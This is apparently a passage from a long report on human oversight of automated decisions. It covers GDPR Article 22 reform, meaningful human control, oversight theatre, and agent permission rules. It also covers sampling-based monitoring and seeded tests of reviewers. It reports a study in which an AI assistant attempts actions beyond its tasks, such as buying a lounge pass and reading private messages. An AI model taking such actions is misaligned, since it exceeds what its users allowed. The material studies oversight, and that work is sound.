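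The UK also loosened the rule itself. A company generally no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data. It must inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Meaningful human involvement before the decision now frees a company from fewer duties, so companies should have less incentive to fake it than in the EU, though they still have some.

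California's rules are more specific about what a reviewer has to do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, have the authority to change the decision, and actually analyse the output along with any other relevant information.

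Earlier drafts of the California rules also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have resembled *SCHUFA*. The final version dropped this provision, so the rules do not cover a business whose staff analyse each score and then nearly always follow it. California also lets people opt out of some automated decisions, but a business can usually avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. As in the EU, human review can come before or after the decision, and the business has some choice about which.

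### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The amended Article would list the conditions under which a company may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

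The Commission presented this as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that it turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and gives companies much more discretion over what counts as necessary for a contract. The first change may matter less than it appears, since the same three conditions would still apply. The second would make a practical difference, because people could no longer argue that an automated refusal was unnecessary on the grounds that an employee could have handled the application.

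EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reports that in February 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, deleted the Commission's amendment from its draft and left Article 22 as it was. By April the Article was under negotiation again. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the next draft, describes a compromise that several member states had asked for. The compromise kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, but put the Commission's view of contracts into a recital, an explanatory paragraph that courts use to interpret a law.

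A further Council of the EU (2026) draft, from May, again gives people the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions and keeps their rights to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision. According to its recital, a company may automate a decision even if a person could also make it, but should choose the less intrusive option if several automated methods would work equally well. This compares only automated methods, whereas the test in WP251 is whether any other effective method, including a human one, would intrude less.

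With this change, the company running the online world would no longer have to show that hiring 417 reviewers was impractical before it relied on the contract exception. It could let the administrator suspend players and pay about 42 people to hear appeals. It would also have less reason to employ twelve people to click "approve", since a lawful exception would be easier to get. Players would be less likely to have a person look at their case before a suspension took effect, but they would keep the right to ask for a human review afterwards, which is more useful if the reviewer has time to read what they write.

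The Council was due to agree its position in June, but eight member states led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the trade association AAVIT. It reached agreement on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. That report and White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrate on AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data, and neither mentions a change to Article 22. They give no sign that the Council returned to the Commission's version, but they don't establish that the May wording survived intact.

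Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* reports that members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy part of the package. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position, and the two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Until a final text takes effect, companies have to follow Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

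## What makes human control meaningful if nobody reviews each decision?

Article 22 concerns a person's part in a single decision, but when a machine makes 5 million decisions a day, people can take part in very few of them. Meaningful human control is a standard for the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, so a system could in principle meet it even if nobody reviewed its decisions one by one.

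### From weapons to a general theory

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the non-governmental organisation Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons, but it still has no universally accepted definition.

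Supporters of meaningful human control wanted more than an operator somewhere in the "kill chain", the series of steps that leads to an attack. As *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains, such an operator has little time, often lacks complete information, and tends to accept what the machine proposes. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought that commanders could keep control by following proper targeting procedures before sending the weapon out.

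*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a general theory that could settle such disputes. It starts from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone in the grip of a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper treats the machine as part of the process through which people act, and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

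The first condition is tracking, which means the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. It must give the right answer, and it would have to give a different answer if those reasons were different. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It was right about those photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

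The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what the system does. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

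Neither condition requires a person to be close to the decision in time or space. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore deny that a human must decide on every attack, though they thought the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition on a real battlefield. People can also improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a lane to itself.

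### The two conditions in the online world

Suppose the company has a manager sign all 5 million of the administrator's decisions in batches, with the authority to veto any of them. The manager signs both a suspension based on solid evidence of fraud and one based on a misunderstanding. Since the manager would sign whatever the reasons, the signature adds nothing to tracking. If the manager doesn't know how the administrator detects fraud and assumes that the engineers will answer for its mistakes, the signature adds nothing to tracing either. The company might then have no meaningful human control over any of the decisions, even though a manager signed them all.

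Now suppose nobody reviews individual decisions. A policy team writes the rules for suspensions, and engineers test whether the administrator follows them. The head of the policy team knows how often the administrator makes mistakes, can change or stop it, and accepts responsibility for what it does to players.

To test tracking, the engineers could take 1,000 real suspensions and make two altered copies of each. In one copy they change a fact that should matter, for example by adding proof that two accounts with suspicious trades belong to a brother and sister. In the other they change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the player's language. If the administrator responds to the right reasons, it will lift many suspensions in the first set and hardly any in the second.

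This arrangement could satisfy both conditions even if nobody vetoed a decision. It would still make mistakes, because tracking requires the system to be only reliable enough for its purpose, and that may be little comfort to a player who is wrongly suspended.

People can also deliberately use a system under meaningful human control to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he or she knows can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is to blame. Similarly, if the company told its administrator to suspend players who criticised the company, the administrator might be very well controlled.

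### Whose reasons, and how much tracking?

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to human reasons, but doesn't specify whose. The company may want to keep costs down, suspended players want a fair hearing, and victims of fraud want fast suspensions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that choosing among these reasons is a moral question their definition leaves open. Two people could therefore agree on everything the administrator does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

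The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has proposed that systems should track only good reasons, rather than whatever motivates their users. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that this can go too far. If a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund, there are excellent reasons not to go, but it's far from obvious that the car should refuse.

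Kozlovski's main objection is that good reasons often don't settle a choice. In the online world, one careful moderator might delete a borderline joke and another might leave it up, and neither would be wrong. The administrator has to do something with every such joke. If its builders haven't noticed this choice, it may settle thousands of cases in a way that no person decided on.

The conditions are also hard to measure. Tracking is a matter of degree, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out, and the required degree depends on the setting. The test with altered cases would measure tracking, but only for the reasons the engineers thought to vary. Tracing is even harder to measure. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner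 logic. The company could have an executive sign a statement accepting responsibility, but this would show little about what the executive understood.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the two conditions into something engineers can use. They propose that designers should:

- define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate;
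- make sure that people and machine have compatible representations of what they are dealing with;
- give people no more responsibility than matches their ability and authority to control the system;
- link the machine's actions explicitly to people who know they are responsible.

Researchers from several fields developed these properties in discussions and illustrated them with self-driving cars and automated hiring. The properties help a designer notice what is missing, but they don't set a threshold for meaningful control.

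### Extending the theory to AI agents

AI agents raise a further difficulty because they carry out long series of actions, and the harm may come from the series as a whole rather than any single action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But over a week it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor could review every refusal and find nothing wrong.

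Baum and colleagues use an existing distinction between reasons close to an action, such as a full calendar, and more distant ones, such as a professor's duty to supervise students. An agent can respond perfectly to the close reasons and miss the distant ones. They therefore want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. Afterwards, the person reads the agent's records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda.

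In the online world, the agenda might require equal treatment for speakers of all languages, so inspectors would know to compare suspension rates between languages.

Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. A million machine-written justifications that nobody can read would not count as inspection. Baum and colleagues conclude that the owner of a high-risk agent should put off using it if it can't be made to follow an agenda and show whether it did.

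Their account is philosophical, and they don't report testing it. They limit it to one person supervising one or more agents, and say it would need further work where an institution is in charge. The administrator belongs to a company, and the players it affects did not write its agenda.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

People can be held responsible for a machine they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines several high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and argues that people often misplace responsibility in this way. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

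Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The two officers could certainly have investigated more carefully, but the chief shared responsibility for his department using the system at all, since by his own account it was wrong 96% of the time.

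If a newspaper reported that the online world had suspended thousands of innocent players, the company could blame the reviewers who approved the suspensions. Their names would be in the records, but the records might not show who decided that 0.17 seconds was enough for a review. Blaming the reviewers would violate Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' requirement that responsibility match ability and authority.

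But not every operator who gets the blame is a scapegoat. A reviewer who had twenty minutes, the full file and the authority to reject a suspension, and still approved one that was obviously mistaken, would deserve some of the blame. The company may deserve some too, because one person's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's.

### Approving the system before it starts

Green argues more broadly that human oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable. The argument rests on a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen require that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to catch errors, which most of the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The promise of oversight reassures the public and gives officials a reason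 to use an algorithm they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court needed to be satisfied that it was good enough to do so.

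Green also argues that better reviewers would not solve the whole problem. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, may be unjust even when the system is accurate. Effective human oversight would make these uses harder to oppose.

Green would instead make government agencies get approval before they use an algorithm, in two stages. First, the agency has to show in writing that the use is appropriate. This depends on how much human judgement the decisions need and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

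| | Decisions need little judgement | Decisions need much judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely automated | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must also show by experiment that people can oversee the system, preferably testing laypeople first and then practitioners. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure, under which city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

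A large number of decisions doesn't prevent this kind of veto, because a council can spend a month examining a system whether it will make a hundred decisions a day or 5 million. Under Green's scheme, the online world might let the administrator delete obvious spam but leave accusations of harassment to people until tests showed that the administrator helped.

However, the council approves the system as it is at the time, and a later update may behave differently, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring it. A council can also approve systems without scrutinizing them, especially if its only information comes from the department that wants the system. Green offers precedents for public approval, but no evidence of better decisions comparable to the evidence against human oversight. The proposal is meant for governments. A private company has no elected council, so a regulator would probably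 have to approve its systems.

### Is a person owed a human answer?

Green judges human oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions and prevents harm. But a player who loses an account may feel entitled to an answer from a person, even if that person would rightly uphold the suspension.

Baum and colleagues argue that people who put an agent to work must answer to those whose interests their role requires them to protect. If a professor's agent keeps turning a student away, the student is entitled to demand an explanation from the professor, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent decided, and even if the professor did nothing wrong. The professor might justify the refusals, offer an excuse, show that the agent didn't cause the problem, or apologise.

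The disputed step is the claim that someone can owe an answer without being at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened, and they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the professor had an earlier opportunity, when writing the agenda and taking precautions against that type of harm.

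This claim to an answer is narrower than a claim to have a person make the decision. Green cites one scholar who advises against a general right to human decisions, and another who argues that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. Someone who accepts both views could let a machine block a fraudulent trade but want a person to decide whether a message was harassment.

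Someone can answer for a decision after it is made, and only when asked, but they have to know the reasons for it. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an invented recruiter who rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an opaque system, unaware that it is biased against Black women. Herbert can say that he followed the recommendation, but not why the system made it, so he is little more than a messenger. A reviewer who reads the administrator's summary aloud to a suspended player would be in the same position.

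The person who wrote the rule is better placed to answer for it, and may also be able to change it. If the person who responds to an innocent player has no power to correct the mistake, the player could get a polite explanation but still not get their account back.

### A veto over rules

Forty reviewers can prevent some errors more effectively by vetoing rules than by reviewing individual cases. Suppose the administrator works under 300 rules. With 240 hours a day between them, the reviewers could spend 48 minutes on each rule every day. If one bad rule causes 500 of the day's 5,000 errors, vetoing it prevents 500 errors a day. That is about 200 times as many as the reviewers would correct by reading random cases and catching half the errors in them.

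Vetoing rules works only for errors with a common cause that someone can find. If the other 4,500 errors are separate misreadings of separate messages, there is no rule to veto. An administrator that learned from examples may not have a written rule behind its mistakes, and retraining it to remove one mistake may introduce others. Wrongful vetoes also become more serious, because a reviewer who strikes down a good rule against fraud lets through all the fraud it would have stopped.

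### A veto over plans

People who use programming agents can review a plan before the agent starts work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that they look at plans more closely.

They may well do so, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A plan combines many steps, and a user may reject the whole plan because of one of them. If users objected to each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, then

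*share of plans rejected = 1 − 0.97ⁿ*

where n is the number of steps in a plan. With 16 steps, this comes to 39%. Users who paid no more attention to plans than to single requests could therefore produce exactly the difference that Anthropic found.

Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started the task. Anthropic gives no sample sizes for the comparison and doesn't report how many rejections were justified. A better test would hide the same dangerous step in some plans and in some single requests, and count how often people noticed it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did this only for single requests.

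Approving a plan gives people control only if the agent keeps to it. Someone has to check that it does, or the agent has to stop and ask before departing from the plan.

### A veto written in advance

Users can also decide on a whole class of actions in advance by setting standing permissions. In practice, many people give up their veto this way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much.

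*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether ordinary people do better with rules about consequences they can understand. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given the assistant, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

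One group, the 34 people mentioned earlier, approved or denied every action. The second group, of 44, used a model that approved some harmless actions and referred the rest to them, including all seven excessive ones. The third group, of 35, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

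The people who wrote rules did worst, blocking 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked to approve or block each action and 54% for those with the model. After adjustment, the rule writers were 20 percentage points behind the first group and 14.5 points behind the second, though the 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

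Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why they approved so much. People who chose "ask" may have been more permissive than those who chose "never", but this can't explain the result for the whole group, because that result also counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already protected themselves. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

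"Never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions, but also 11 necessary ones. In the private information category, every action was excessive, so "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. Even there, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what the assistant would try to do.

Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because 19 of the 35 rule-writers joined later, when the study was recruiting only for that group. Without them, the gap between writing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points. The simulated day, the broad categories and the single chance to write rules are more important limits. A policy team that revised its rules after seeing the results, as Baum and colleagues recommend, might do much better.

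The experiment still suggests a problem online. If the policy team also answers most hard questions with "ask", those decisions go back to the reviewers, who can handle only 4,800 a day. That is fewer than one decision in a thousand, so the team has to give a definite answer for all the others.

### A veto over the whole system

A stop button also works at any volume, but it halts correct decisions along with wrong ones. The administrator makes about 208,000 decisions an hour, of which about 208 are wrong. Pausing it for an hour prevents those errors but delays nearly 208,000 correct decisions. If each delay does equal harm, the pause is worthwhile only if an average error does about 1,000 times as much harm as a delay. If a faulty update makes one decision in ten wrong, an average error needs to do only nine times as much harm.

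The company can limit the disruption by stopping only part of the system. For example, it could take away the administrator's power to suspend accounts but still let it delete spam and block suspicious trades.

The person who can stop the system may hesitate to do so while customers are waiting and the company is losing money. Agreeing on a limit beforehand would help. For example, the company could halt automatic suspensions whenever more than 1 in 100 is wrong. To apply that limit, it needs a reliable, recent estimate of the error rate.

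## Can checking a sample replace checking every decision?

A company can estimate an administrator's error rate without reading most of its decisions. Factories solved a similar problem with acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularized. The US standards agency, NIST, says in its handbook page *What is Acceptance Sampling?* that the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet, because testing a bullet uses it up, but if it tested none, soldiers might discover the duds in battle.

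An inspector draws n items at random from a batch and counts the faulty ones. If c or fewer are faulty, the inspector accepts the whole batch, including the untested items. Otherwise, the inspector rejects it.

Online, a batch could be one day's 5 million decisions, and the sample size n could be 4,800, the number of cases that forty reviewers can read. Suppose for now that the reviewers judge every case correctly, and that the batch passes if they find nine errors or fewer.

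| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors expected in the sample | Chance that the day fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.5% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 9.6 | 49% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 14.4 | 91% |

Quality engineers call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Vandenbemden, in *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*, lists both among the ideas that came from the work of Dodge and his colleagues. Here, an administrator working normally fails about one day in forty, and one whose error rate has doubled still passes half the time. Lowering the limit below nine would catch more bad days but raise more false alarms. To reduce both risks, the company needs a larger sample.

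These chances depend on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the batch. If the administrator made 50 million decisions a day, the company could learn just as much about the error rate from 4,800 random cases. Sampling therefore stays practical as the number of decisions grows, unlike per-decision review, although the same error rate would mean ten times as many wrong decisions at that volume.

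### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers find no errors at all. If a share p of the decisions is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is given by

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n*

because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

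If reviewers find no wrong decisions in 4,800 sampled cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 1,600, or 3,125 wrong decisions a day. If they find none in a month's sample of 144,000 cases, the limit falls to about 104 a day, provided the administrator did not change during the month.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The same question applies to reviewers who report no errors. If they recognise only half of the errors they open, the limit doubles to 6,250 wrong decisions a day. If an administrator gets 1 decision in 1,000 wrong, reviewers who catch every error they open would have a clean sample on fewer than 1% of days. A run of clean samples might therefore mean that the reviewers have stopped looking.

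### A fault that lasts

Some errors come from a fault that keeps producing them. Suppose an update makes the administrator mistake a new kind of gift between players for fraud, and this spoils 200 decisions a day. If f is the share of decisions the fault spoils and d is the detection rate, the chance that reviewers find none of its errors in t days is

*(1 − f × d)ⁿᵗ*

If reviewers recognise the mistake on sight, d is 1. One day's sample then has about an 83% chance of missing the fault, but the chance that ten days' samples all miss it is only about 15%. If a fault lasts, random sampling has repeated chances to find it, even when reviewers check less than 0.1% of decisions.

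But by the tenth day, the fault has caused 2,000 wrong decisions. If reviewers recognise half of the errors they see, the chance that they still haven't found one is 38%. If they do no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the chance is 77%.

The formula also assumes that each sampled case gives reviewers an independent chance to notice an error. If every reviewer believes that such gifts are fraud, d is zero, and further sampling won't raise it.

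Reviewers who find one error may still miss the fault that caused it. Over ten days the sample contains nearly fifty errors, but on average only two come from the faulty update, and somebody has to notice that those two are related. Perfect reviewers have a 57% chance of finding at least two errors from the update, and reviewers who recognise half of the errors have a 25% chance. The company is more likely to connect them if it records the cause of each error and not just the count.

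### More checks where mistakes do more harm

With a plain random sample, reviewers spend nearly all their time on trivial decisions. If the administrator issues 2,000 permanent bans a day, only about two will be among the 4,800 sampled cases.

Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. The company could have people review all 2,000 bans before they take effect, which takes 100 of the day's 240 reviewer hours, and sample the other 2,800 cases from the remaining decisions. This makes the check on those remaining decisions modestly weaker. If reviewers found no errors in the sample, there could still be as many as about 5,400 wrong decisions a day, up from 3,125.

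The company then has to weight each group by its real size. Suppose reviewers find 40 wrong bans, and 3 errors among the other 2,800 cases. The raw error rate is 43 in 4,800, or 0.9%. But scaling the 3 errors up to all 4,998,000 other decisions gives about 5,355 errors. Adding the 40 wrong bans puts the administrator's overall error rate at about 0.11%, roughly an eighth of the raw figure.

The groups being sampled need not differ in severity. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals over veterans' benefits, samples about 137 cases a month from its old appeals procedure and 164 from its new one. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's auditors, the Board samples more of the new cases because they have had more errors, and a less certain error rate takes more cases to measure.

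### Stopping before the day is over

Once the reviewers have found ten errors, the day's decisions have failed the check, and there is no reason to wait for the rest of the sample. If a bad update makes 1 decision in 100 wrong, reviewers find the tenth error after about 1,000 cases, or 75 minutes into a six-hour day. If 1 in 10 is wrong, it takes about eight minutes. This works only if reviewers sample decisions the administrator has just made, because if they check a day's decisions the next day, it is too late to stop them.

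A sequential test also counts correct decisions as evidence. After each case, it divides the probability of the results so far at an unacceptable error rate, say 1 in 100, by their probability at the normal rate of 1 in 1,000. An error is ten times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so it multiplies this ratio by 10. A correct decision multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.

Suppose the company restarts the ratio at 1 every morning and halts the administrator if it reaches 1,000. Four errors in the first 250 cases are enough to trigger a halt. At an error rate of 1 in 100, the halt comes after 500 to 600 cases on average, or about 40 minutes. At the normal rate, the chance of a false halt is at most 1 in 1,000 on any day, compared with 1 in 40 for the ten-error rule. The company has to fix the limit in advance, because someone who keeps looking at the results and stops whenever they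 seem bad will eventually halt a good system.

After a few months without problems, the company may want to check fewer decisions. Dodge proposed a way to do this in 1955, and *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) explains that such plans skip some batches after a run of good ones. The paper also uses a measure of how long a sudden change in quality goes unnoticed. For software, that measure matters more than the good record, because a single update can change every decision at once. The company would be safer skipping checks only while the administrator stays the same.

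### Testing the reviewers

Real reviewers veto some correct decisions and miss some wrong ones, which can make the estimated error rate badly wrong. If they veto 1% of correct decisions and catch half of the wrong ones, they report about 50 errors in 4,800 cases, of which only two are real. The administrator would seem to be wrong 1% of the time, ten times the true rate, and would fail the check every day. A second reviewer therefore has to confirm each reported error before it counts, which takes about two and a half hours a day.

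The company needs to plant known errors among the real cases (a seeded test) to estimate what share of errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors, the company can estimate the true total by doubling the number of real errors they confirmed.

Airports have long used planted threats to check their baggage screeners. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes several purposes. The system gives screeners more threats to find, which matters because people miss rare targets more often. It gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. It also records their hit rate, and under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before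 they go back to work if their rate falls below a minimum.

Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats, but they may not catch the same share of real ones, because a screener who learns to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the test images, they judged about a third to contain an obviously misplaced object or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags.

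In the online world, the company could plant 240 errors among each day's 4,800 cases, which would take up 12 reviewer hours. One case in twenty would then be wrong, instead of one in a thousand. Over thirty working days, each reviewer would see 180 planted errors, enough to measure their detection rate to within about seven percentage points. The company could make realistic errors by altering a decisive fact in an old case. But it can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so the test would not reveal that every reviewer misunderstands the new gifts.

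### Sampling in mass adjudication

Governments sampled decisions about people long before AI. In the 1983 book *Bureaucratic Justice*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied how the US Social Security Administration decided disability claims, and argued that better management would help claimants more than hearings and court review. According to a hostile review by Greenberg (1984), *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, Mashaw reasoned that appeals did not influence how officials decided the vast majority of cases.

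*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) describes a weak internal check, a quality review of Social Security's judges. The reviewers noted only fairly clear errors, and to avoid delaying payments, they looked at cases too late for anyone to correct a wrong award.

An average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so a 1% gain in accuracy seemed to justify a 60% increase in administrative spending. Mashaw thought this too simple, because some errors matter more than others. Refusing someone who is gravely ill is far worse than misjudging a borderline case that could reasonably go either way. Mashaw therefore saw some sense in concentrating on clear errors, which is also a reason to give permanent bans more attention than borderline jokes.

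The Board of Veterans' Appeals provided the best test of whether sampling improves decisions. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. Because the drafts were chosen at random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) could compare reviewed cases with similar unreviewed ones. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, which covered nearly 600,000 cases, they found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won a reversal.

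The Board reported an accuracy of 91–95%. But according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, nearly three-quarters of the appealed cases in which the Board's reviewers had found no error came back to the Board. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because veterans are more likely to appeal weak decisions and the appeals court often sends cases back for a poor explanation rather than a wrong result. The random comparison is much stronger evidence, but it would miss any improvement that affected all cases equally, such as judges taking more care because any draft might be picked.

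Ho and colleagues blame the programme's design. The sample was meant both to correct errors and to produce the accuracy rate by which others judged the Board, so each error the reviewers found made the Board look worse. The reviewers used a very lenient definition of error. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames knew the programme first-hand because he had run the Board's quality review office.

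The Board still measures its errors this way. In fiscal year 2022, its reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the new procedure. GAO estimated from this sample that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions contained at least one error, unless judges corrected them first. Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board didn't track what they did with it, so nobody knew whether judges had corrected the errors. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and no one checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined.

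Online platforms also publish sampled measures. In 2021, YouTube began reporting its "violative view rate", the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Reviewers judge a random sample of videos that people have watched. The rate reflects rule-breaking videos that YouTube failed to remove, but not acceptable ones it removed by mistake, because no one can watch those. The online world would likewise miss wrongly removed messages if it sampled only the messages still on display.

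In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, Ho and Sherman (2017) reviewed the research on improving officials' decisions. They found that ongoing methods such as monitoring and peer review worked better than later audits and appeals, but this ranking is tentative because they found few rigorous studies.

### The player outside the sample

The main objection to sampling is that it protects players as a group but rarely helps an individual who is wrongly suspended. A random sample has less than one chance in a thousand of including that player's case, and an accurate measure of the company's error rate doesn't help the player.

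Greenberg, who heard disability appeals as a Social Security judge, objected to Mashaw on similar grounds. Greenberg wanted claimants to have a hearing in which the official who made the decision had to defend it, and called Mashaw's book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy".

*Statistical Adjudication*, a law article, examines a proposal that would take sampling further than quality control does. A court facing many similar lawsuits would decide a random sample of them instead of each one. That may be tolerable when the dispute is about money, since the court can award everyone an average, but a decision about whether someone keeps or loses an account can't be averaged.

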